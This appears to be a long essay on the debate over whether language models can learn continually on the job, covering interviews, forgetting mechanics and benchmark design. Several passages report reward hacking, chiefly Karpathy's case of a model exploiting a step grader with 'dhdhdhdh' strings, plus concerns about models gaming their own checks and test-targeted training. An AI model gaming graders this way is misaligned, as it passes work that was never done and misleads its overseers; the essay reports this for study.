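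Patel thought that children learn a great deal by imitation. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy, and that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to trial and error, and said that anybody who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Pope, by contrast, attributes the human leap almost entirely to culture preserving what individuals learn.

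Sutton and Patel agreed about learning at work. Under what Sutton calls the big world hypothesis, the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, including what a particular client likes. In his design, the agent would store what it learns on the job directly in its weights. Once one agent had learned, others could start as copies of it, which he thought would save far more effort than learning from people. But he was wary of merging what the copies later learned, because an agent that absorbs all of another's knowledge might also absorb something like a virus and, as he put it, lose its mind. Patel's pooled learner would have the same problem.

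Sutton did not claim to have a finished replacement. He said that no current method is good at getting a system to apply what it learns in one situation to another. Standard training finds a solution to the problems it is used on, but when there are several solutions, it does not favour the one that will also work elsewhere. He thinks that when models do generalise well, it is because researchers have adjusted them until they did. An agent that learned only from experience would also have this problem.

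Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because all learning is continual, and he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Starting a company is good evidence that he believes this, but an agent that had learned something difficult and useful without first learning from human text would be better evidence that he is right.

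### What Karpathy, Sutskever and Hassabis would add

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, once tried something close to what Sutton recommends. He told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*, in October 2025, that he had worked at OpenAI on an agent that learned to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a lot of computing power and learns nothing. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and they work much better. This was only one project, using the methods of its time, but it is a case where starting from human text made learning from experience possible.

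Karpathy also thinks that comparisons with animals leave out evolution. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it obviously hasn't learned by trial and error. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining, which he calls "crappy evolution". He would keep the language model and give it something like sleep. He suggested that a person builds up a context of what has happened during the day, and that the brain turns some of it into lasting change at night. A language model has no such stage. To add one, developers would need the model to review what happened, generate practice material from it and train on the result, perhaps changing only a small, separate set of weights for each user.

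Patel compared how much information a model stores per token of training data and per token of context. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights store roughly 0.07 bits per token. A token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy said this was why a model gives vague answers about a book from its training but good ones about a chapter in its context. But he did not want the weights to hold more. He thinks models already memorise too much, and that people learn general patterns partly because they are bad at memorising. Ideally he would remove most of a model's factual knowledge and keep only what he calls the cognitive core, which would look things up when it needed to.

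Karpathy saw two obstacles. The first is that models repeat themselves. ChatGPT knows about three jokes, he said, and a model that reflects on the same chapter ten times will produce nearly the same reflection each time. Each reflection looks fine, but a model that trains on too many of its own gets worse. The second is that reinforcement learning wastes most of the information in a model's attempts, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model attempts a problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the correct answer, training encourages every step in those three, including the wrong turns.

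Developers could use a second model to grade each step, but the first model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Karpathy described a case in which the scores suddenly became perfect. When people read the solutions, they found that these began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", to which the grader gave a perfect score. Developers can train the grader to reject that string, but there will always be others that it scores highly. This is a practical example of the reward cheating that Byrnes worries about, in a system that had no plans and only did mathematics.

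Karpathy expected language models to need perhaps three to five more changes to their training methods, and guessed the result would still be a giant neural network. Patel asked whether continual learning might emerge if developers rewarded models for doing well over many sessions, as in-context learning had emerged from pretraining. Karpathy doubted it, because a model always restarts from the same place.

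Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, thinks the more basic fault is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", as he told Patel in November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He gave the example of a coding agent asked to fix a bug. It fixes the bug but introduces another, and when the user complains about that one, it brings back the first. Yet such models did extremely well on difficult tests. Sutskever suspected that developers were choosing training tasks with the tests in mind, perhaps without meaning to.

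Ilya Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are extreme versions of the first. He accepted that evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, since both skills mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people may just have a better learning method than models do.

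Part of what is missing may be a reliable inner sense of how things are going. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately, without an examiner, when it is going badly, and can drive after about ten hours. In reinforcement learning, the value function plays this role by letting an agent learn from a mistake before the task is over. Sutskever thought value functions would make training more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without them. He had ideas about the deeper principle but would not discuss them, because machine-learning companies no longer share such ideas freely.

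His company, Safe Superintelligence, depends on those ideas. It had raised $3 billion, and Patel noted that by public estimates OpenAI was spending five or six billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, and that testing a good idea takes little computing power. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips each. He imagined success as a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, very eager and rather ignorant, that would learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would do much of this learning on the job, after the company had released it.

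Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed abilities that AI still lacked several times between January 2025 and January 2026. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* collects some of these statements. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and said that systems should be able to invent hypotheses, not just prove existing ones. Programs could already play Go superbly, but he wanted to know whether one could invent a game like it. In a podcast that December he mentioned continual learning and world models. In January 2026 he told Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AI reaches human level, along the lines of continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows. He did not call for abandoning language models, and said that the known techniques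 still had plenty of room for improvement.

### Amodei's doubt that anything is missing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was the least troubled. In July 2025 an interviewer read him part of Patel's June essay and asked whether models' inability to keep learning was a glaring weakness. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), Amodei first replied that AI could change the economy even if nobody ever solved the problem. He imagined a Nobel-winning biologist who could not read new textbooks or absorb any new information. That would be a handicap, he said, but ten million such people would still make a lot of discoveries.

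He then argued that the problem was probably easier than it looked. Models learn within their context, and he saw no reason in principle why a context could not hold 100 million words, by his estimate roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Another option was to update the weights, for example by training with an inner loop, in which the agent learns during a single episode, and an outer loop, in which it learns across many. Two years earlier, he said, people had considered reasoning a fundamental obstacle, and then reinforcement learning and letting the model write down its thoughts had dealt with it. He expected greater scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve continual learning too. The comparison is fair, but it rests on a single case, and reasoning had the advantage of problems whose answers a program can check.

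Amodei and Patel debated learning on the job in an early 2026 conversation, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei said that few people complained that Claude Code lacked a year's experience at their company. He said a new programmer might need six months to understand a large codebase, while the model just read it. Patel answered that software is unusual because the code is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it showed that some learning on the job is only reading.

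They can both be right, in which case how far Amodei's approach will go depends on how much of a job people have written down or could write down. He thought that an AI could do even the work of Patel's video editors by studying old interviews, audience reactions and past edits, and by asking the staff questions. He saw clumsiness with computers as the main obstacle. Patel's answer is the example of the saxophone, since some skills can't be conveyed in words, but it is less clear that video editing is one of them.

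Patel also objected that context lengths had stopped growing. He said they had risen from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 in 2023 and had stayed near that since, while users reported that models handled very long contexts badly. His figures were somewhat out of date, since some models could take far more by then. Amodei blamed the poor performance on training with short contexts and then serving long ones, and called the whole matter an engineering problem. Hassabis had just listed more efficient contexts among his possible breakthroughs, so the two laboratory leaders disagreed about whether the same improvement needed a discovery.

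Amodei's remarks on training environments partly answered Patel's December argument. He expected reinforcement learning to generalise as developers moved from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and said the environments were not meant to teach each skill separately. He expected this to repeat what happened with earlier models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other text, but GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the web. If he is right, buying environments is a way to produce a better learner, so the spending doesn't show that the laboratories have given up on building one.

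He told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But he thought broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" without it to bring about both AI worth trillions of dollars a year and the security risks that worried him.

### One phrase for several abilities

These people describe what is missing in similar terms, but they mean different things. Karpathy's complaint that you cannot tell a model something and expect it to remember could partly be about forgetting facts about a user, which a product can remedy with a database. Patel wants a model to gain skill. An assistant could know his name, his guests and his views on semicolons and still be no better at choosing clips. Sutskever wants a system that learns from few examples and applies the lesson widely, while Sutton wants one that continually discovers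 things from its own experience. Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" for the same thing, according to a forum post about him.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. AlphaProof found new proofs through practice, but it needed so much practice that it was hardly a quick learner. An agent that mastered any job in ten hours but forgot it overnight would satisfy much of what Sutskever asks for and be useless to Patel. OpenAI's Astra solved long-standing problems in mathematics, but people had posed those problems, so it fell short of what Hassabis asked for in January 2025. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had solved continual learning, and most of these speakers would still say it had solved a different problem from the one they raised.

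Some of these abilities also matter more than others for the autonomous-learning transition. Remembering a user's preferences brings it hardly any closer. An AI that learns on the job accumulates skill, but customers still choose its tasks and judge the results. The inner sense of how things are going that Sutskever described is much more like what Byrnes calls discernment. Combined with learning that never stops, it would come close to everything Byrnes describes. Patel expected an early, broken version of continual learning to give people plenty of warning. If that version turns out to be good memory of a user or a workplace, people may learn little from it about how near the transition is.

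### What the speakers knew and what they had to sell

Patel contributed a good deal to the apparent agreement about continual learning. Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever all made these statements on his podcast, and Amodei made his first statement in reply to Patel's words and his second on the podcast. Sutskever described Patel as having advocated continual learning more than other people had. Because Patel raised the problem with all four experts, their agreement is weaker evidence of its importance than if they had each arrived at it separately. Readers don't need an expert to tell them that a released model's weights stay fixed. Insiders could help more by saying how close anyone is to changing this, but they say little about it.

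Sutskever would not describe his method, and Amodei would not tell The Singju Post's interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, why Claude was so good at programming. Karpathy, who was judging mostly from published papers, had seen nobody show convincingly that a model could learn from its own reflections at full scale. But he said the laboratories are fairly closed, so "who knows what they're doing now". That he had not seen it done is therefore weaker evidence against it than it would be in a more open field. His experience with coding agents also went out of date quickly. In October 2025 he found them of little use for an unusual program he was writing, and a few months later Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves.

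Most of the speakers had money at stake, and their opinions tended to match their financial interests. Amodei, whose company sells language models and had raised almost $20 billion by July 2025, expected language models to be enough. Sutskever believes ideas now matter more than size, and his much smaller company makes sense only if that is true. This doesn't make either of them insincere, since people often found or join companies because of what they already think. Sutton, for example, had preferred learning from experience for decades before he had a company to promote.

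Statements that researchers and laboratory leaders made against their own interests deserve more trust. Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25 per cent, which does not help his company sell them. Hassabis runs one of the largest developers of language models and still thought that breakthroughs might be necessary. During the months when Patel argued that a humanlike learner would make most training environments pointless, his podcast carried advertisements for Labelbox, which supplies them.

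Outsiders can't always check a forecast, even after its date has passed. In the spring of 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The forum post about Hassabis, from that December, calls this wrong even for Anthropic. Amodei told Patel early in 2026 that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, and that people had misread it as a claim about jobs. Only someone with access to Anthropic's records could settle this, and a prediction about when a model learns "like a human" would be much harder to judge.

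### The discussion in September 2026

For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel talked to three researchers whose companies let them speak fairly openly. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge, who has argued that alignment generalises further than capabilities, is chief technology officer of Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill leads model training at Baseten. Patel asked them to suppose that superintelligent machines were not transforming the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Because he asked them to assume this outcome, their answers explain what might go wrong but don't predict that it will.

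Millidge answered that AI might excel at everything people put into a test or a training environment but never generalise properly outside them, and that continual learning might also prove extremely hard. He thought this unlikely, since reinforcement learning was already producing some of that generalisation. He had written the previous year, in a passage Patel quoted, that the enormous effort of preparing expert examples suggested that models still lacked "the critical core of learning". He had also moved his expectations slightly later that year.

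Schulman agreed with the scenario but talked about judgement. He said each new model amazes people but begins to seem stupid after a month or so, because its weakest abilities, such as checking its own results, limit its work. A model can write far more code than a person, but it doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. He could not say how many more times this cycle would repeat. O'Neill asked how far today's approach, a transformer with reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that a chip could run.

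The page for the same episode includes an advertisement in which Patel describes how his team uses Grok Bot, an agent from xAI. It reads the transcript of a rough cut, matches his notes to the right moments, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him the clips it selects. Fifteen months earlier, he had rated AI models five out of ten on tasks that included choosing clips. A paid endorsement is poor evidence of quality, and Patel still employs editors, although according to the advertisement they no longer have to sort through hours of footage. But the agent appears to manage this part of the job with a memory file, the sort of written notes he had compared to teaching the saxophone by letter.

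## Arguments over whether language models can learn on the job

If an agent can learn how Patel likes his clips from a file of preferences, it might also learn the rest of an editor's job from written notes. Several of Patel's critics think that notes, or something not much more complicated, would be enough. Whether they are right depends partly on where the agent stores what it learns.

### Five places to keep a lesson

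Suppose an agent maintains the software of an online shop that has charged some customers twice. After hours of work, it finds the cause. When the payment server is slow to answer, the shop's program treats the payment as failed and tries again, although the first payment often went through. The agent fixes the bug. It has also learned that a payment may have gone through even if this server hasn't answered, which is useful for later work.

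At that moment the lesson is in the context, together with the code, the error logs and every wrong guess the agent made. The context keeps more detail than any other place, but this takes a lot of memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory called the key-value cache. O'Neill and Partridge point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that this cache can quickly become larger than the model's weights. For the Llama 3 model that Patel discussed with Karpathy, that would happen at about 440,000 tokens, assuming two bytes per weight. The lesson disappears when the session ends, or sooner if the product shortens the session to a summary that omits it.

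The agent could instead write a note in a memory file saying that if the payment server doesn't answer, it should check whether the payment went through before trying again. The note takes up almost no storage. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a common setup in which every new agent receives a short file that points to longer documents it can search. The paper reports that this works, but not very well yet, and suggests that models may not be very good at writing notes or using them. To write a good note, an agent must work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not. The note doesn't help if the next agent never opens the file, and it does harm if the shop changes its payment company and nobody deletes the note.

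An agent also includes an ordinary program that controls when the model runs, what input it gets and what happens to its output. Somebody, possibly the agent itself, could change this program to test every edit to the payment code against a simulated slow payment server. Each edit would then take a little longer, and because the change would preserve the precaution but not the reason for it, a programmer tidying up a year later might remove the test.

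Agents also use tools, and this one could write a tool that retries a payment only after checking that the first attempt failed. Any agent that used the tool would get the right result, even with no information about the bug. But a badly made tool produces the same error every time, and an agent with thousands of tools may not pick the right one.

Finally, a developer could train the model on the session to store the lesson in its weights. The model could then use the lesson without looking it up, and might apply it to other systems in which silence is ambiguous. But running a model is cheap only when many users share the same weights. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) estimates that the large model DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when it generates more than 2,400 texts at once. A single user with private weights might need over a hundred times as much computing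 power per answer. A small set of extra weights for each customer, called an adapter, might avoid most of this extra computation. Pooling everybody's lessons in one model would also avoid most of it, but would bring back the danger of vandalism by users.

Changing the weights also invalidates earlier tests of them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification" and describes it as a bigger drawback than computing time, because benchmark reports and security reviews all refer to one fixed file. The next round of training could also overwrite the shop's lesson.

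### Why new training damages old skills

A model with only two weights can show the problem. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by its weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 to an old question with inputs (1, 1). A developer then trains it on a new question with inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. Because the second input is 0, only $w_1$ affects the answer, and training raises it to 3. The model now gets the new question right but answers the old one with 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have answered both correctly, but training left $w_2$ at 1 because nothing in the new material showed that the old answer had become wrong.

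Pretraining avoids this by mixing all subjects together. If one step improves the model's chemistry but damages its French, training on French sentences soon repairs the damage. If a developer trains a model only on the payment bug, any damage to its French remains because the training data contains no French sentences.

In a real model, researchers can measure the conflict for each weight. Let $g_j^{\text{old}}$ and $g_j^{\text{new}}$ be the rates at which the errors on old and new material rise as weight $j$ increases. Training on the new material changes the weight by $-\eta\, g_j^{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. This changes the error on the old material by roughly

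$$-\eta\, g_j^{\text{old}}\, g_j^{\text{new}}$$

If the two rates have opposite signs, the old error goes up. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports opposite signs for between 50 and 75 per cent of the weights in the models it examined, so a developer could not avoid the conflict by leaving a few weights unchanged.

In experiments with small image tasks, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the training steps that changed a model's outputs most tended to do the most damage to an older skill.

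Some of the forgetting may be a side effect of how developers train models. Each time a model learns that a certain word comes next, training slightly lowers the scores of all the other words. The score of a word that never appears in the new material therefore only falls, and Adam, a widely used training method, enlarges these reductions. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting to this effect. Changing one setting of Adam, for the affected words only, removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting without harming the new learning.

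Forgotten material may also still be in the model. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes how learning a new fact pushes the model's internal representations of similar old facts in one shared direction. The network then rescales them, which shrinks the differences between them, so the old facts are still there but hard to retrieve. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, likewise detected traces of facts that a model could no longer use to answer questions.

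A simple remedy is to mix old material in with the new. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* recounts a theory that the human brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing an event quickly and the cortex then learning it gradually among other memories. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* (2025) tested this remedy on Llama models with 100 billion tokens of text in each of several languages, and the models learned more stably and without forgetting. The online shop could not easily use this method, because it doesn't have the text its model was first trained on.

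Networks can also have the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes it harder for them to learn anything new. According to Sequoia Capital, when Sutton calls forgetting curable, he is referring to the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps replacing little-used units in the network with fresh ones, which deals more directly with loss of plasticity than with forgetting.

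### Byrnes's argument about imitation

A developer who doesn't update the weights avoids all these problems, but the agent then has to learn through its context and notes. Byrnes thinks these can't replace what he calls real continual learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he distinguishes information, such as which server is slow, from knowledge, which includes new ways of understanding the world. He writes that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert, and that no context would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

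Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, an older AI system that learns Atari games by trial and error. It begins by playing at random, and a fixed rule keeps changing its weights so that it plays better. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict a Q-network's moves as the Q-network learns the game Breakout over a million steps, and then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may play much as the Q-network did at the stages covered in training. But if both continued for another ten million moves, the Q-network might discover strategies it had never used before, while Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would not.

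The Q-network improves because its weights change millions of times, and each change builds on earlier ones. The transformer would have to work out the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations, while its own weights stayed the same. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would eventually find the Q-network's learning rule. But training a transformer searches only among transformers, and it settles on the one that behaves most like the Q-network. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to learn what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out, with code that changes the weights. A developer who does that is running the learning algorithm, not imitating it.

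Byrnes thinks the same goes for people. A language model could imitate a man called Joe before or after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but it could not imitate the learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to the years Joe might spend building a field that nobody has written about. Byrnes therefore expects that frozen models sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would not develop new sciences, whereas human geniuses would.

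This argument does not rule out training loops that change the weights. Byrnes says that a model trained repeatedly on its own output would be a real continual learner by his standards, though whether it would achieve anything is a separate question. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes one such loop, in which the model reads a series of texts and chooses where in its own weights to store each one. Its training rewards it for absorbing new text without losing the old. Byrnes doubts that a closed loop like this could invent useful concepts and absorb them, but he does not argue for that here. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because a company could build such a loop.

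The essay is also about imitation, but companies now train their models with reinforcement learning as well. When a commenter raised this, Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several claims. He said he also believed the stronger claim that reinforcement learning could not teach a frozen model to learn this way.

### The commenters' objections

One commenter objected that a model does not have to do all its learning in a single calculation, because it can write itself a reminder, such as where to look first for a certain kind of bug, and read it later. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would not be able to solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks.

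Byrnes's reason is that a transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and the concepts in linear algebra build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without some grasp of matrices. A student who struggles with the book for weeks learns as she reads, so a page that made no sense in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model processes every page with the same weights. Byrnes argues that its own notes don't help, because they are just more text to process with those weights.

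The commenter answered that writing gets around the limit on layers, because a model can feed a conclusion from its last layer back into its first layer as words. With enough reinforcement, a model might learn to write explanations that suit it particularly well. He agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought AI could automate AI research without passing it, because that field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left to find. If so, a system that falls far short of what Byrnes calls real learning could still help build one capable of it.

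Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment. He cited indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend each year on pretraining data and the trouble models have with large, unusual codebases that aren't on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but also the more ordinary explanation that models do better with more practice.

Other commenters blamed the transformer's design rather than imitation. A network that carried a very large internal state from one step to the next could in principle use that state instead of changing its weights. Byrnes agreed but thought that no one could train such a network in practice. One commenter then built a tiny example, training it on runs of 50 steps to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines. It continued to learn correctly up to step 100. A network with frozen weights can therefore continue a learning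 process beyond the length it was trained on, though this process involves little more than keeping running averages.

Byrnes also disputed a commenter's reading of a chart from published experiments in which a frozen network copied a reinforcement learner and appeared to outperform it. He suspected that the chart showed only the learner's early attempts, while the network had trained on the learner's later, better ones. He compared this to watching a friend take an hour to find a video-game boss's weak point and then beating the boss in five minutes. The commenter agreed that he had misread the chart.

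### The case for context, notes and frequent new models

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is asking for the wrong thing. Lambert's *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) compares the industry to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers to the Boeing 737 as fast as they can. He expects that language models will never learn continually as people do, but that language model systems will still learn continually. More context and computing power would produce something indistinguishable from the human ability. He calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. In August 2025 he predicted that models' grasp of context would begin to seem magical within 18 months.

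In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz responds to Patel's saxophone comparison. He points out that the student's notes could run to millions of words, that she could have tools, and that the teacher could send in the same student in the same state of mind as often as he liked. Mowshowitz says that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. But most of the learning would then be his own. Patel was evidently not persuaded, since he used the comparison again in August 2026.

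Mowshowitz has better answers to Patel's everyday complaints. If a model writes well only after seeing a few paragraphs of Patel's style, Patel can start each session with examples of past edits. If Claude Code keeps undoing an improvement, a comment in the code can explain the change, as it would for a human programmer. He also thinks Patel's hundred hours were not much time. Employers often wait years before a new employee earns back the cost of training, and few people have put comparable effort into teaching an AI system one job.

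By February 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had changed his mind after using new coding agents. He reported that Claude Opus 4.6 would search his computer for similar past projects before starting a new one. It might notice that a dataset had needed an unexpected preparation step two months earlier, and plan for it this time. Ball struggled to see why this wasn't learning on the job. The shop's agent would need to do the same sort of thing with its payment bug, and Claude did it without any change to its weights. But Ball describes finding and reusing a fact, which is easier than acquiring an editor's judgement.

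The same month, the economist Samuel Hammond made a more technical argument that context is almost enough for models to learn on the job. The key-value cache makes a model behave as if its weights had changed, and in simple cases one layer of a transformer can do the equivalent of one training step. But he still expects companies to turn the cache into a small change to the weights at the end of a session, much like the sleep Karpathy proposed, and then check that the updated model still behaves like the old one.

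Hammond and Mowshowitz add that companies release better models every few months. Mowshowitz points out that a customer who had trained lessons into one model would have to train them into the next or stay a version behind, whereas notes carry over. Hammond thinks frequent releases leave little for true continual learning to add, and that doing without it avoids the privacy problems of models that permanently remember their users' data.

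New releases do not replace learning about a particular workplace, however. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines that Anthropic trains a new model every month on successful coding sessions. Each model would have more general knowledge of programming, but no knowledge of the current state of one company's project. The shop's next model may have better knowledge of payment systems and still lack the information that this particular server is slow.

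### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of Patel's June 2025 essay but not with its claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn at work. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he guesses that people mostly notice when something has gone well or badly, either from a colleague or by their own judgement, and then adjust a great deal in response. An AI system could learn by reinforcement from the same two sources.

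Greenblatt thinks that AI systems do this worse for two reasons. They are poor at checking their own work in ways that remain reliable once they are trained to pass the checks. Karpathy's grader, which gave "dhdhdhdh" a perfect score, failed in this way. They also learn less from each example. A programmer who had once charged customers twice would probably never trust that server again, but a model might need hundreds of such incidents to learn the same lesson. Greenblatt considers both weaknesses matters of degree and says both are improving.

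When someone asked him for evidence that models were learning more from each example, he conceded that there was no great public evidence of recent improvement in the reinforcement algorithms. He inferred the improvement from the companies' strong incentives and from signs that more capable models learn faster, so his claim about the trend rests partly on guesswork about laboratories' private work.

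He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He believed models failed at most other work because they were confused or bad at acting as agents, not because they couldn't learn on the job.

Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime. In 2025 he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ operations soon, the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes. By his calculation, if an AI system learned as much from each example as the best people do, with as little computation, companies would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns that efficiently, because companies can make up for slow learning with more data, practice and computing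 power.

### Which results would settle the disagreements

Ball and Byrnes could watch the same agent avoid the same double charge and still disagree about whether it had learned anything. No experiment will settle this, because they disagree about what "learning" means. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Lambert quotes, asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. The answer again depends mostly on how one defines learning.

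An employer could test Patel's practical complaint by giving an agent one job for six months, letting it keep any notes, and comparing its improvement with a new employee's. The model would have to stay the same, or a new release could explain the improvement. If the agent improved as much as the employee, Patel would be wrong about notes, whether or not people called the process learning. The result may well differ between jobs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared notes with several kinds of training and found no method that was best for every task.

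Such a test would have to measure more than recall. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* lists other things to check, including whether a system drops outdated beliefs, combines new facts with old knowledge and brings up a fact when it is relevant, even if nobody has mentioned it. For example, the shop's owner might ask for a faster checkout page without mentioning payments. An agent that had learned the lesson would consider the slow server before shortening the time the page waits for it.

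Byrnes and his commenters disagree about facts that experiments could test. The linear algebra experiment would be expensive because the model would have to be trained from scratch on filtered text. A small model's failure would be weak evidence about a large one, but a clear success at any size would be strong evidence against Byrnes. He suggested a cheaper test of imitation: stop showing the transformer its teacher's moves well before the teacher has finished improving, and see whether the transformer keeps improving on its own. Even if both experiments supported Byrnes, Lambert and Ball could still be right about most jobs, since very few employees ever have to master a field that no book covers.

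To test Greenblatt's view, researchers could measure how many examples successive models need to learn the same lesson, and whether each model's judgement of its own work stays accurate after the model is trained using that judgement. Steady improvement on both measures would support him. If both barely improved while models got better in other ways, that would favour Sutskever's view that something basic is missing.

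The most important experiment for the autonomous-learning transition, which Byrnes leaves open, would let a system train on its own ideas in a subject with no equivalent of Lean, with nobody choosing which ideas to keep, and test whether it continued to improve. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests also checking whether each thing the system learns makes the next one easier to learn, as it does for a mathematician. If the system kept improving this way for months, Byrnes would be wrong about language models, and the transition might already have begun. If it soon stalled, notes and long contexts might still give companies very useful AI employees without bringing the transition much closer.

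## Experiments that measure learning across tasks

In 2026 several research groups tested whether doing earlier tasks helped agents with later ones. An agent typically did a few dozen tasks in a row, and no run came close to six months in one job.

### Telling learning apart from ability

An ordinary benchmark clears an agent's memory after every task and averages the scores. The average measures how well the agent performs when it starts fresh, but not whether it improves with practice. Keeping the memory between tasks isn't enough to measure improvement, since a strong agent can score well throughout without learning, and scores can rise because the later tasks are easier. The tasks also need to have something in common. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, points out that solving one problem from a mathematics contest may not help with the next, so a series of such problems is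 a poor test of learning.

A better method is to run each task twice, once with whatever the agent has kept from earlier tasks and once with its memory cleared. The difference between the two scores is the gain. In the notation introduced earlier, new experience $e_n$ changes an agent's weights and saved state from $(\theta_n, s_n)$ to $(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1})$. If the agent updates once after each task, and $r_t$ is its score on task $t$, the gain on that task is

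$$g_t = r_t(\theta_{t-1}, s_{t-1}) - r_t(\theta_0, s_0)$$

This works equally well for an agent that changes its weights and one that only keeps notes.

The scores in the next table are invented. An agent answers five batches of questions about a company's database, and the company reorganises the database between the third batch and the fourth. Each row shows what the agent would score out of 100 on every batch if researchers tested it at that point in the sequence. Bold marks the agent's score on each batch when it reaches that batch.

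| When tested | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | **40** | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| After batch 1 | 80 | **60** | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| After batch 2 | 80 | 80 | **70** | 50 | 40 |
| After batch 3 | 75 | 80 | 85 | **45** | 35 |
| After batch 4 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 80 | **60** |
| After batch 5 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 80 |

The agent would get the scores in the top row if its memory were cleared. Its gains from memory are therefore 0, 10, 30, −5 and 20, which average 11. The cleared agent averages 44, which is 56 points below the maximum, so the normalised gain is 11 out of 56, or about 20 per cent. A different agent that scored 75 on every batch, with or without its memory, would have a much higher average score than this one but a gain of zero.

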